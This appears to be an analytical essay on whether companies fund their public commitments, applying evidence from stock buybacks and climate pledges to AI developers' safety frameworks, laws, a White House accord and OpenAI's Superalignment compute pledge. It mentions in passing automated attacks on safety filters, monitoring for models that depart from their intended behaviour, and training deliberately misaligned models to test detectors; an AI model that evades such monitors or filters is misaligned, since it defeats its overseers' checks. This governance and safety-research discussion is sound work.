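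Westphal and Zajac found a similar pattern in their earlier study of executive pay, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994). Many companies announced long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to tie a chief executive's pay to shareholders' interests, but 54 percent of those plans never granted any shares. Unused plans were especially common at companies with powerful chief executives and poor past performance. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy.

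*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) used data from more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that share prices could rise substantially when a company announced a plan, even if the company never used it. Adopting a plan for show also deterred other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control. If the same is true of AI developers, an unfulfilled safety pledge could do further harm by making a law or a stronger board seem unnecessary.

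Westphal and Zajac found no sign that investors learned to discount such announcements, even as evidence of unused repurchase plans built up, although the theory of cheap talk predicts that they would. One reason they offer is that an investor who doubts a plan will still buy the shares if he expects other investors to believe it. A safety pledge could keep its value for a similar reason, because a customer or recruit who doubts it may still prefer the company that everyone else regards as responsible.

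### An agency that came to follow its own procedure

Organizations sometimes come to follow policies they first adopted only for show. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik describes a government agency in a post-Communist country that adopted a formal procedure for dividing its budget. At first, the officials in power trusted their own judgment and kept allocating money as they always had, while the paperwork made it look as if they were following the new rules.

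To keep up the appearance and protect its old way of working, the agency hired people who could operate the formal procedure. They had been trained in such methods and believed in them. As their numbers and influence inside the agency grew, the procedure eventually did decide who got the money.

This one agency was chosen for its interesting history, so it can't show how often rituals become real. The mechanism is plausible at an AI developer, since even safety researchers hired mainly for the company's reputation will want chips, know what the company promised and be able to describe the shortfall to colleagues. But the agency's newcomers stayed and gained authority over the budget. Safety researchers who only advise, or who resign when they don't get what they need, would leave the ritual in place.

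### How budgets drift from strategy

In the agency Tilcsik studied and in many of the companies Westphal and Zajac studied, someone with power preferred the old arrangement. In large firms, a priority can go unfunded even when everyone at the top supports it.

Joseph Bower's *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), a study of investment decisions inside a large diversified company, describes how projects get funded. Specialists and junior managers spot a need and define a project. Middle managers then decide which projects to champion, and they stake their reputations on the choice. By the time a proposal reaches senior executives, it has a sponsor and favorable numbers, and they rarely turn it down. They influence the outcome mainly in advance, through how they measure performance and reward people. On this account, a company's real strategy is the sum of many separate allocation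 decisions, whatever its official strategy.

According to Robert Burgelman's research on Intel, the company's leaders still regarded it as a maker of memory chips in the early 1980s. But Intel assigned factory capacity according to the profit each product earned per wafer of silicon, and microprocessors earned more than memory. Production planners who followed this rule moved capacity away from memory month after month, so much of it had already shifted by the time Intel's leaders decided in 1985 to leave the main memory business.

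A developer could let its safety research decline in the same way. If Larch's scheduling system gave priority to the jobs closest to a product release, safety experiments would wait longest whenever chips were short, because they seldom have a release date. Larch's leaders might sincerely deny that anyone had cut safety research.

Past budgets strongly influence new ones. In *How to put your money where your strategy is* (2012), Hall, Lovallo and Musters, writing for the consultancy McKinsey, compared the capital each business unit received in one year with what it had received the year before, using fifteen years of data on more than 1,600 American companies. The average correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean that the pattern had not changed, and for a third of the companies it was 0.99. A later article in *McKinsey Quarterly* reports that companies which measure their own correlation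 often find it well above 0.9.

Inertia on the scale that Hall and colleagues found is compatible with a large change in a small budget. Suppose Larch gave 50 percent of its compute last year to one product team, 30 percent to a second, 15 percent to a third and 5 percent to safety. This year the shares are 47, 28, 15 and 10. Larch has doubled its safety share, yet the correlation between the two years is 0.995, because the large teams dominate the calculation. The finding is better evidence that companies rarely take much from their biggest units.

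Inertia can also be sensible. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that moving resources can cost too much, and that companies in capital-intensive industries often commit money more than five years ahead. They still found that the third of companies that moved the most capital earned shareholder returns 30 percent higher than the third that moved the least. But McKinsey sells advice on this subject, and companies that are doing well may find it easier to move money.

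Managers often notice the shortfall. Sull, Homkes and Sull (2015), two business-school researchers and a consultant, surveyed managers for *Why Strategy Execution Unravels*. The CFA Institute (2015), a professional body for investment managers, gives the sample as 7,600 managers in 262 companies across 30 industries. Only 11 percent believed all of their company's strategic priorities had the money and people they needed. Fewer than a third thought their company moved money to the right places quickly enough, and a fifth said it moved people between units well.

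The problem is less severe than the 11 percent figure suggests. A manager whose company funded nine priorities out of ten would still have to answer no, and managers have an interest in believing that they deserve more. The survey also measured opinions, and its companies were not a random sample. Still, it suggests that underfunded priorities are common. If Larch's safety team had less compute than it was promised, Larch would resemble most firms that list priorities, and the shortfall alone would not show that Larch cared less about safety than about its other aims.

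### Corporate climate pledges

Climate pledges resemble AI safety pledges more than buybacks do. Companies make both voluntarily, under pressure from the public and possible regulation, and much of the harm from breaking them falls on people outside the company. Keeping them can also mean spending less on the business that currently earns a company its money.

In *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (2022), Mei Li, Gregory Trencher and Jusen Asuka compared the four oil companies' words, actions and investments from 2009 to 2020. They counted climate-related terms in annual reports, rated what each company had pledged and done, and examined its production and spending. The companies, especially BP and Shell, talked more about climate and clean energy over the period. But their strategies consisted more of pledges than of concrete steps, and their spending on clean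 energy remained small and hard to trace. Li, Trencher and Asuka concluded that accusations of greenwashing were well founded.

Even the companies that talked more about clean energy spent only a small share of their capital on it. CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies, estimated in 2018 that low-carbon investment since 2010 had come to about 2.3 percent of capital spending at BP, 1.3 percent at Shell and 0.2 percent at Chevron and ExxonMobil. The companies that talked more did spend more, so their statements gave some indication of which of the four was most interested in clean energy, but were a poor guide to how they divided their money.

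BP later made a promise that would have passed the first part of the resource test. In August 2020 it said it would raise its low-carbon investment tenfold, to around $5 billion a year by 2030, and cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent. It weakened the production target in 2023. In February 2025, under a new chief executive and while an activist investor was buying its shares, BP cut planned spending on its low-carbon businesses to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion a year and raised spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion. The reversal was easy to see because the pledge had stated an amount and a date.

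Most companies attract far less attention. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu traced 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020, in a 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change* called *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*. The results were:

| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% |
| Missed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

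A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it, leaving the outcome unknown. Disappearances outnumbered admitted failures by more than three to one. The success rate was 61 percent for the whole group, but 88 percent among only the companies that reported a result.

Missing their targets did these companies very little harm. The press covered only three of the 88 that failed. The researchers detected no significant reaction in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental shareholder proposals. Yet coverage had become more favorable and ratings had improved when companies first announced their targets. In the terms of the signaling models, companies benefited from being believed even though the expected penalty for failing was almost zero.

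A majority still met their targets, which is more than a cynic would expect. Some of the targets were probably easy, and the pandemic reduced many companies' emissions in 2020 without any effort on their part. Emissions targets also differ from promises to devote a share of resources to safety, because they measure a result rather than an input. A company can reach an emissions target by luck or by selling a factory, but it can deliver a promised amount of compute only by allocating it.

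### What helps a promise survive

Outside monitoring seems to help if it produces specific figures on a regular schedule. In the early 2000s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to disclose how much of their own stock they actually bought back. It wanted to stop suspected abuses, according to *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007). In *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior* (2015), Alice Bonaimé compared repurchase programs before and after the change and found that companies completed more of what they announced once they had to report it. Other causes, such as the general boom in buybacks during those years, could also explain the increase. But the finding is consistent with the emissions targets, where companies could stop reporting without anyone noticing.

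Powerful outsiders don't necessarily check whether a company does what it announced. Large institutional investors had the means to find out whether companies bought back their shares, but companies with more of these investors were no better at carrying out the buybacks they announced. An AI developer's investors, cloud suppliers and government customers may also be able to check whether it funds its safety commitments but have no interest in doing so, particularly if the promised work would delay a product they want.

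Advocates inside the organization matter when they have authority over the money. Tilcsik's newcomers changed the agency's budget after they had gained influence there, and independent boards made companies somewhat more likely to carry out their repurchase plans. In Bower's account, the advocate can be a middle manager, so a safety team may gain more from a manager who champions its request for compute than from a supportive speech by the chief executive.

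The evidence for named budgets is weaker, since none of these studies compared otherwise similar promises with and without one, but there are good reasons to expect them to help. Repurchase plans specified an amount but no timetable, so a company could put off buying indefinitely without breaking its word. And if next year's allocation largely copies this year's, an existing safety budget is likely to be renewed, while one that has only been pledged has to be taken from teams that expect to keep what they have. BP's reversal shows that determined new leadership can still abandon a commitment that has both a timetable and an existing budget.

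### How far do the rates apply to AI developers?

Averaging these rates and applying the result to AI developers would be a mistake, because the rates concern different promises and there are too few AI developers for a rate to be very informative. Suppose that twelve developers each made one safety pledge and each had a 60 percent chance of keeping it, independently of the others. They would keep between 4 and 10 pledges about 96 percent of the time. An observer might call the industry dishonest after seeing 4 kept, or reliable after seeing 10, although the underlying chance was the same.

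Budget inertia affects AI developers differently because they grow so quickly. An oil company with a steady budget has to take money from one division to give it to another. But if Larch's compute grows from 100 units to 250 in a year, it can raise safety's share from 5 to 10 percent by giving safety 25 units, and the other teams will still grow from 95 units to 225. Growth therefore removes a common excuse for not funding a priority, that other teams would have to be cut, but it also means that a flat safety budget becomes a smaller share of the total.

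Several developers were founded by people who said they were worried about dangerous AI, and many of their employees share that concern. This probably makes their safety teams better advocates than the sustainability staff of an oil company. Westphal and Zajac found that powerful chief executives bought back fewer shares, and attributed this to a conflict between the promise and what the chief executive wanted. A founder who wants the safety research could instead use the same power to protect it. The research would then depend on one person's continuing interest, and outsiders would have little way to tell if that interest faded.

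The timing of a promise may also help predict whether it will be funded. If later adopters of incentive plans were more often seeking legitimacy, the same might be true of AI developers that published safety frameworks only after most of their competitors had done so or a law required it. This is a guess based on evidence from another industry and another decade, and it needs to be checked against what each framework commits its developer to fund.

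It seems reasonable to start by expecting that a developer will deliver some of what it pledged, that the amount will depend on who controls the chips, and that the developer is more likely to leave a shortfall unreported than to admit it. Evidence about a particular developer should be able to change these expectations quickly. For example, one verified year of chip-hours would be better evidence about Larch's safety team than the average outcome of a thousand emissions targets.

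## Do safety frameworks, agreements or laws oblige developers to fund safety?

Agreements and laws now call on the largest AI developers to write safety plans, form safety teams or hire outside auditors, but they mostly leave each company to decide how much to spend on these measures. Few public obligations on AI developers are as exact as BP's pledge on low-carbon investment, which stated an amount and a date.

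An obligation that names no sum can still make a developer spend money, as Larch's filter showed. But Larch could keep a promise to "develop appropriate safeguards" with one engineer and a small grant of chip-hours. So whether an obligation leads to spending depends on how specific it is about the work, who checks it and what the developer loses by doing it badly.

### How specific are the safety frameworks?

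Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve frameworks that METR compared. The study comes from SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, and uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a framework defines the maximum risk the company will accept in each area of danger. A score of 0 percent means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50 percent means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 percent means it meets the highest possible standard.

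The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies. They scored only the frameworks, not research papers or reports on individual models, because a company may have done something once without promising to do it again. They also gave evasive wording such as "we may consider" lower scores than "we will".

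The table gives the results for seven large developers and the median for all twelve. The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision from any of the twelve on each point.

| Developer | Overall | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
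| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 54% | 75% |

These scores are low against a deliberately high standard. Aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspiration. The comparison with the best existing provisions is fairer because at least one competitor has already put each provision in writing.

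The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions combined would score 75 percent and the median company scores 20 percent. Governance is also probably the cheapest of the four areas to improve. Appointing a senior risk officer and a few internal auditors costs very little compared with a training run, and other industries have already defined these roles. Developers have less excuse for not stating who is in charge than for not estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, which nobody yet knows how to do.

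Stelling and colleagues checked twelve frameworks for an executive with specific responsibility for risk, and the median score was zero. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role. Most frameworks therefore don't identify the responsible person that the resource test requires. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit. A good governance score would not show that a budget exists, because the governance criteria cover decision-making, advice, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

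Vague wording makes underfunding harder to detect. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards later, without specifying them in advance. If Larch specified its filter now, outsiders could estimate its cost of $20 million a year and ask whether that money was available. They could not do this if Larch promised only to develop suitable protections later.

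Every company scored below 25 percent for risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept. Frameworks relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a stated way to measure them. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that doesn't state its tolerance sets it implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. Those safeguards depend partly on the budget, so a company that spends less on safety can end up accepting more risk without announcing a lower standard.

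The twelve companies also promised almost nothing about looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified, and all of them scored between 0 and 10 percent on this. Such a search has no natural end point, and a developer could assign two people to it or two hundred. Committing a fixed amount of resources would protect this kind of work best, because managers can put it off without missing a test or delaying a release.

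A framework can understate or overstate what a company does. If Larch hired all six specialists and published nothing about them, it would score below a competitor that described an excellent testing program and hired two. xAI's framework committed it to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests and limitations. A draft of the framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft limits for cyberattacks.

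Rankings also depend on what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's has more discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores so that others could check them.

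The study is best read as a measure of how much an outsider could hold each company to in 2025. It is already partly out of date because the researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, and Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is closer to a work plan than safety frameworks are. It lists goals with target dates in four areas: security against theft and sabotage, safeguards against misuse, alignment (ensuring models do not cause harm on their own) and public policy. Many of the goals require several departments to work together. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will create a "forcing function", meaning pressure that helps the company coordinate and set priorities. It believes its Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way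 when the company was preparing stronger protections for its more dangerous models.

Anthropic's safety goals bind it only weakly, since it would lose little but reputation by missing a date. The company reserves the right to change the goals, though it promises to try not to weaken them simply because it can't carry them out. The public text doesn't give an amount of compute, staff or money for any goal, though the parts Anthropic has redacted may. Anthropic shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect directors.

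Since Anthropic keeps a log of changes, it is possible to follow what became of the goals that the Roadmap contained in May 2026.

| Goal in May 2026 | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of two experimental security projects | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", according to Anthropic |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to Anthropic, by a policy framework |
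| Checks that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly carried out, then retired |
| Better internal testing of safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Broad improvements in security | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with two areas added |

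The two experimental projects, which Anthropic calls "moonshots", are the closest thing in the Roadmap to a test of whether a public deadline protects resources. One was a mock research environment with extreme security, including isolation from outside networks. The other was a way to prove that a model's answers came from a particular set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline for the first phase, Anthropic postponed that deadline by four and a half months. It had decided to "focus the relevant resources" on the broad security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

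The date did not secure resources for the work. A team that relied on it would still have lost staff or chips shortly before it was due to finish. If the Roadmap had bound Anthropic to keep those resources in place, Anthropic would have had to take the extra resources for its broader security work from somewhere else, such as a product team.

Because Anthropic had committed to a date, it had to explain the delay. It announced the delay before the deadline, gave a reason and set a new date. The companies whose emissions targets disappeared did none of this. Anthropic's explanation is also reasonable, because a company should be able to move its security engineers to more useful work, and finishing a less useful project on time would not make anyone safer.

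Outsiders can't check the explanation because they don't know the total number of security staff. Suppose Larch has 40 security engineers, 10 on an experimental project and 30 on general improvements. If it moves 8 from the experiment to the general work, it still has 40 security engineers. If it moves only 4 of those 8 to the general work and sends the other 4 to a product team, it has 36. Larch could publish the same explanation in both cases without saying anything false, though in the second it would omit the 4 engineers who left security.

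A published minimum of 40 security engineers would rule out the second case while leaving Larch free to choose between projects. Amador and colleagues found that this arrangement, a minimum with discretion above it, is best under fairly broad conditions. Anthropic's Roadmap is nearly the reverse, with dates for particular projects, which the company may have good reason to change, and no minimum for the total. A minimum would be more useful to outsiders than the dates.

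Anthropic did at least a large part of the delayed work. In October, it reported that it had built prototype environments and run its own workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. It had not concentrated on matching physical security, "in favor of other work". Despite its doubts in May, it now planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It had also built a prototype that checks where a model's outputs come from. While developing it, the company began attaching digital signatures to all its internal traffic of model outputs, which revealed one rare and harmless error. Anthropic evidently put resources back into this work after May, though outsiders can't tell whether it restored all of them.

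Anthropic's record on alignment is weaker. Its goal was to have systematic checks by October 2026 on whether it trained its Claude models in line with their "constitution", a public document setting out how it wants them to behave. It made adherence to the constitution a core measure in its assessments and kept the document up to date. It also checked a sample of training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It tested its arguments for the models' safety less extensively than it had intended. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

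There may be good reasons for each of these decisions. Dropping a check that finds nothing is often sensible, although the check could have found nothing because it was too weak. But the Roadmap now has no dated goal under alignment, the area whose research has the least obvious commercial return. The goal of monitoring all critical AI development partly fills the gap, since Anthropic intends the monitoring to detect models that depart from the constitution, as well as espionage and theft.

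Something similar happened with data retention, or how long Anthropic keeps records that could help it detect misuse. The company finished an internal report on 29 March and promised to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not, explaining that it was undertaking a major project on the subject and thought other internal processes would supply enough pressure. That could be true, but it means the company does the checking instead of the public.

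Anthropic did much better on its goal for testing safeguards, finishing more than two months early. It wanted a way to attack its own protections that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounty entries on eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days each time, while the bounties took weeks or months.

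A goal like this, with a measurable result and a comparison decided in advance, partly makes up for the lack of a budget, because Anthropic could not have reached it without assigning people and chips to the work. But Anthropic judged its own success, and it has yet to publish the fuller account it plans. The goal of broad security improvements will be harder to assess. Anthropic has promised "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and in October it added the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platform. It kept the same target date and did not say whether the extra work came with extra staff.

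Anthropic publishes amounts for some of its other commitments. Its Transparency Hub page on voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, lists a four-year partnership with the Gates Foundation worth $200 million in grants, credits and technical support, $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, and an initial $150 million for a fellowship program. The page has no comparable figure for the company's own safety research. Money for outside organizations is easier to disclose because competitors learn little from it about how the company builds its models. But competitors would not learn much from one annual total for safety staff either, so secrecy only partly explains the missing figure.

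### "Sufficient resources"

Nobody outside Anthropic can compel it to follow its Roadmap. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies jointly and publicly promised to provide "sufficient resources" to carry out their safety commitments.

"Sufficient" has a clear meaning only if the work is clearly defined. Larch could call its two specialists and 20,000 chip-hours sufficient because they were enough to run the tests it chose to run. To show that Larch needed six specialists, a critic would first have to know which tests it should have run. The phrase would therefore be most useful alongside a framework that described the tests in detail, but Stelling and colleagues found few such details.

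The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so a regulator could not fine a company under them for providing too few resources for safety. By the time of the SaferAI study, six signatories had not published the framework they had promised, though anyone can check for one on a company's website. A promise of sufficient resources is much harder to check, so companies probably feel no more pressure to keep it.

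### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale. A company can show that it complies by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk.

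The chapter also contains a measure on staff, money and compute. This makes the chapter the most direct outside obligation, because the AI Office has grounds to ask about the resources behind a framework as well as its wording. A company might be willing to give a regulator figures that it would never publish. If the AI Office knew how many people Larch employed to test for biological dangers, it could compare that number with the tests in Larch's framework.

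The Act imposes the duties, and the Code is a way of showing compliance with them. A signatory that left its safety work without resources would weaken its evidence of compliance and might have to persuade the AI Office in some other way that it was managing its risks. That would be more serious than embarrassment, but it depends on officials asking for the figures and knowing enough about safety testing to recognize a budget that is too small.

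### California's fines

Under California's SB 53, large developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

A fine of that size is small for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, or about $1.1 million an hour. But it matters more how the fine compares with the money a developer saves by breaking its promise.

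Larch saved 280,000 chip-hours and eleven months of specialists' work by cutting its biological tests short. The chip-hours would have cost between $420,000 and $840,000, at $1.50 to $3.00 each, and the specialists another $440,000, at an assumed $40,000 a month. The total saving of roughly $1 million is about the same as the maximum fine for one violation. If Larch had an even chance of being caught, its expected fine would be no more than $500,000. It also released its model about six weeks sooner, which could be worth far more than the saving or the fine.

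The filter is a clearer case, because it costs Larch $20 million a year. If a court counted a whole year without the filter as one violation, Larch would save $19 million even after paying the maximum fine. If the court counted each day as a violation, the maximum would be $365 million, and Larch would have a strong financial reason to buy the filter. How courts count violations may therefore matter more than the $1 million maximum for each one.

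Besides facing fines, a company found to have broken its own safety policy could lose customers, and the case might make internal documents public. Stelling and colleagues think the law may help bring practice into line with commitments over time. The law gives outsiders a reason to read frameworks closely and developers a reason to remember what they wrote.

Unfortunately, it may also give developers a reason to make vaguer commitments, because exact ones carry more legal risk. California could fine Larch for hiring two specialists if its framework specified six, but if the framework specified only "appropriate expertise", the state would have to argue about what was appropriate. SaferAI considers this exposure to be the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. That is a good reason for the public to want exact commitments, but a company's lawyers may see it as a reason to avoid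 them.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic describes it as the best practice it believes in, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. Stelling and colleagues could have scored either document and chose the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

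One advantage of this separation is that a company can experiment more freely with ambitious promises if a mistake doesn't bring a fine. But it also means that a promise of staff or compute in the Responsible Scaling Policy might not be enforceable under SB 53. A court might disagree with Anthropic about which document counts. Until one does, anyone who finds a promise of resources should check which document and version it appears in.

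### The White House Accord

The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. According to reports relayed in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed and drafted the agreement. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

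*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

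The two-page accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
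| Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

Teams and auditors cost money, so the accord obliges its signatories to spend something. It passes more of the resource test than the Seoul commitments because it has dates and describes who should be responsible. But the published terms don't set a size for the team, a budget for the auditor or a deadline for finishing the audit. Larch could comply by giving two employees a new title and signing a contract for a short review in 2028.

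The wording is also looser for the board than for the staff. The companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor, but each "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January, in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The softer promise is unfortunate because a board committee is the body best placed to ask why a safety team received fewer chips than it requested.

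The accord will probably change some companies more than others. Anthropic already publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, shares them with its board and submits them to outside reviewers. Such a company might form its safety team by relabelling an existing one. Companies whose frameworks contain little about oversight would have more to do. Of the six signatories, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had the lowest governance scores in the SaferAI study, at 12, 15 and 16 percent. For any company that lacks an internal team and an outside auditor, adding them would be a real change, even if both started small.

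The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a court could do nothing under it if a company failed to provide the resources. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies had to police themselves. A company that lied about hiring an auditor might break other laws, such as those against misleading investors, but its offense would be lying rather than failing to hire one. The government's main leverage is the prospect of legislation. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

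That prospect gives the companies a reason to comply for as long as legislators are undecided. It gives them less reason to spend generously, because legislators can see whether a company has an auditor more easily than whether the auditor had enough people, time and access. A company could also choose an auditor without the necessary expertise or independence, a weakness that Stelling and colleagues note in any promise of outside review. The published deadlines require an announcement only about the roadmap for technical controls. Unless the companies or their auditors volunteer more, the public could enter 2027 without knowing how many people work in the six safety teams.

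## What happened to OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute?

The White House Accord lets each signatory decide how large its safety team should be, but one signatory, OpenAI, had made a much more specific promise three years earlier. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment and promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to research on controlling very advanced AI. It closed the team ten months later, and people who had worked with the team said it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI maintained that it was keeping its promise, and the wording was loose enough that both could be right.

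### The wording

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team was to find a way to make superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, do what people wanted. OpenAI had no way to ensure this, and thought superintelligence could arrive that decade. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good at this problem as a human one, then scale up the work with "vast amounts of compute". Checking the method would also take compute, because the team planned to train misaligned models deliberately and see whether its tests detected them. A small compute budget would therefore have severely limited the plan.

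OpenAI's announcement worded the pledge in two ways. At the top, OpenAI said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which suggests that the compute was for the team. Further down, it promised the same 20 percent, spread "over the next four years", to the problem of aligning superintelligence. That wording let OpenAI use the compute anywhere in the company for work on that problem. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute.

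OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured or say whether "secured" included chips on order as well as those it could already use. If it had 100 units running and another 200 on order, a fifth could mean 20 units or 60. It also set no schedule for providing the compute within the four years, which end in July 2027.

Many people thought OpenAI had promised more than it did. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post referred to the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if later purchases would count. Even Jan Leike, who co-led the team with OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

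### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In the same series of posts, he said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

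Four days after Leike's resignation, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never had anything close to a fifth of the July 2023 total. According to his half-dozen anonymous sources, OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below what it expected. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, the sources said, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

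The researchers asked for more compute and didn't get it. Those refusals matter more than the size of the budget, because a low figure alone could mean that a new team of about 25 people wasn't ready to use a fifth of a large company's chips in its first year. In December 2023 they published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back their more ambitious ideas.

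The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said that access to chips got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

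Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article on Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The blogger thezvi quotes the article's account of the pledge in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said that most of this compute came from the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

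If each old chip did a third of the work of a newer one, 2 percent of the chips would supply about 0.7 percent of the computation. But using old hardware did not in itself break the promise, because all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was going to be old before the four years were over.

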